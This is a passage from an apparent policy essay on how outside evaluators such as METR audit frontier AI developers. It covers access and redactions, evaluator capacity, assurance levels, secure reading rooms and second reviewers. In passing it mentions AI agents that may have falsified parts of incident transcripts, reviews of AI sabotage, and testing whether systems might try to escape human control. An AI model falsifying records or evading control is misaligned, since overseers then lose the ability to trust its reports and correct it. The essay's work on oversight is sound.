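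The strongest pressure on METR is probably its need for access, since it cannot do this work if companies stop inviting it. METR is unusually frank about this, writing that criticising redactions might affect its future access and that during the OpenAI investigation it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in. These worries affected its decisions on drafting and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. One reader of the investigation blamed OpenAI entirely, for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted neutral investigators to have the kind of access that the US agency for air accidents gets, by law if necessary.

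METR replies, in effect, that voluntary access is much better than none. OpenAI gave it more data each time it asked, and METR hopes other companies will follow. This view seems right for a field in which nobody is legally required to let investigators in, but it doesn't give an overseer reason to treat METR like a body with legal powers. A financial auditor that let a client delete most of the evidence behind its opinion would soon be in trouble, as would a client that asked to do so.

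METR's review terms have not always let companies withhold so much. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that none of them had redacted anything else important to the conclusions. In March, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI. An overseer should read METR's redaction statement before its conclusions, because the statement shows how much the conclusions depend on trust.

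### How many others could do it

Two and a half people working for 11 weeks comes to 27.5 person-weeks, so ten assessments of that size would take 275 person-weeks, or about six people for a year. That is little labour for an industry this large, and METR alone could probably pay for it. But few people understand how companies train these models and are also acceptable to all the competing companies that would have to let them in.

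Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators it works with: SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was also in early talks with several more, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to have expertise in assessing frontier models, own no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible, although the company being assessed applies them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access.

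More reviewers will not necessarily mean more independent opinions on the same question. SecureBio's experts could hardly check METR's estimate of how fast research is going. METR also works with organizations that might want to check it. It is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so METR might be the technical adviser an official there asks for a second opinion on METR's own public report.

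Nobody supervises METR the way five regulators jointly supervise the auditors of device makers. After its first review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, METR warned that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The main protection is METR's reputation for honesty, and a foreign regulator would normally want much more than that before accepting a conclusion without checking it.

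### Assurance levels and graded access

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, much like the better existing outside assessments. The highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. They want frontier companies to start at the lowest level, and the most advanced of them to aim for the next level soon.

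An overseer in another country could use a label like this to decide in advance that a low level is enough for a public warning, while an agreement between rival governments needs the highest. METR's November assessment shows why a single number might also mislead. METR had deep access, but the data came from the company, and METR had no independent way to confirm it. A level also describes how thorough an audit was, as certificates for security products do, and a thorough audit can still examine the wrong thing. For example, a second-level audit of how a company guards its models doesn't help an overseer that wants to know what the models can do.

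A developer can also set different levels of access. Evaluators who only need to know what customers can get from a model can send it questions and read the answers. Those testing for hidden abilities need versions without safeguards, and usually the model's reasoning. Investigators trying to learn how a behaviour arose may need training records or the model's internal numbers, which are the most dangerous things to leak. Developers could agree to these levels in advance, so that evaluators would not have to negotiate access during an incident.

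The published report should state which grade of access the evaluator had, because finding no danger with ordinary customer access is weaker evidence of safety than finding none with the safeguards off.

### Letting several overseers read the file

Overseers could check much more of METR's work without repeating it if they could read the full working papers. Suppose three overseers each sent one expert to a secure room for two weeks. The experts would read the unredacted report, choose their own samples of the data, and write down their views before discussing them. They could then publish a joint statement on whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether anything redacted would change a reader's mind.

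This would take six person-weeks, about a fifth of the time METR spent at Anthropic. If each overseer repeated the whole assessment, the total would be more than 80 person-weeks, and Anthropic's researchers would have to repeat the same interviews three more times.

Sampling would work well for some questions. If agents falsified parts of 7% of the transcripts from the OpenAI incident, an expert who read 40 at random would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of those:

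1 − 0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.95.

The expert would still have to notice the falsification, and reading 40 extremely long transcripts takes a lot of work. The Anthropic evidence would be harder to sample because it depends on how a few important measurements fit together. Each expert would need to read all the main evidence and see whether they independently reached METR's interpretation.

Security is the main objection. In a notice on its own security, METR (2026) reports that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March 2026, and in May tried to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. It believes that they got no sensitive information, but calls both incidents near-misses. Suppose that any organisation holding a copy of the working papers has a 2% chance of losing them in a given year. With one holder the risk is 2%, but with six it is

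1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.11,

or 11%.

A reading room avoids most of that because nobody takes a copy away. But people can still remember what they read, and a single sentence about a successful training method could help a competitor a great deal. Governments also have their own AI companies to promote, so Anthropic might reasonably admit a British expert and refuse one from a country it trusts less. The overseers it refused would be relying on those it admitted, which gives them one more party to trust.

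The evidence also has to be preserved. Illinois, for example, will let developers forbid auditors to copy or keep material, so the developer would have to keep the evidence itself, in a form it could not secretly alter. Without a legal duty to admit anyone, a company could also end reviewers' access as soon as they became inconvenient. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but supports a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the redacted material, which would make Congress less dependent on the company's permission.

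### A second reviewer for disputed findings

When an evaluator and a company disagree, a second reviewer could examine only the disputed point. The August threshold would have been a good candidate. A statistician with no ties to either side could have estimated the speed-up from the private figures before seeing METR's or Anthropic's answer. This might have taken a couple of weeks. The overseers should choose the reviewer so that the company cannot pick a lenient one.

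METR could do something similar right away with little effort. Its team was not unanimous in November, so METR could ask each member to write down an estimate before the discussion, then publish the spread of estimates. Readers would then see whether "about twice" meant that nearly everyone was close to two or that the team had split between 1.3 and 3.

But a second reviewer would probably also have found a figure close to two with a wide margin of error, and the dispute would have continued. There was no rule for close calls. Since an early-warning threshold is meant to warn early, it would make sense to count it as crossed once the evidence makes that plausible, even if not yet likely. METR's finding would have settled the matter under that rule, though companies would sometimes have to act on false alarms.

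Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped investigate the OpenAI incident, has a more basic objection. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity, Cotra argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and Cotra doubts that anyone can develop safety standards from judgments they cannot inspect. A secure room would let three experts check one assessment, but it would not let hundreds of researchers discover that everyone's method was wrong. Some evidence would therefore have to become public even if overseers had all the private access they wanted. Anthropic could start by publishing the older measurements once competitors had caught up with them, which may not take long at the present pace.
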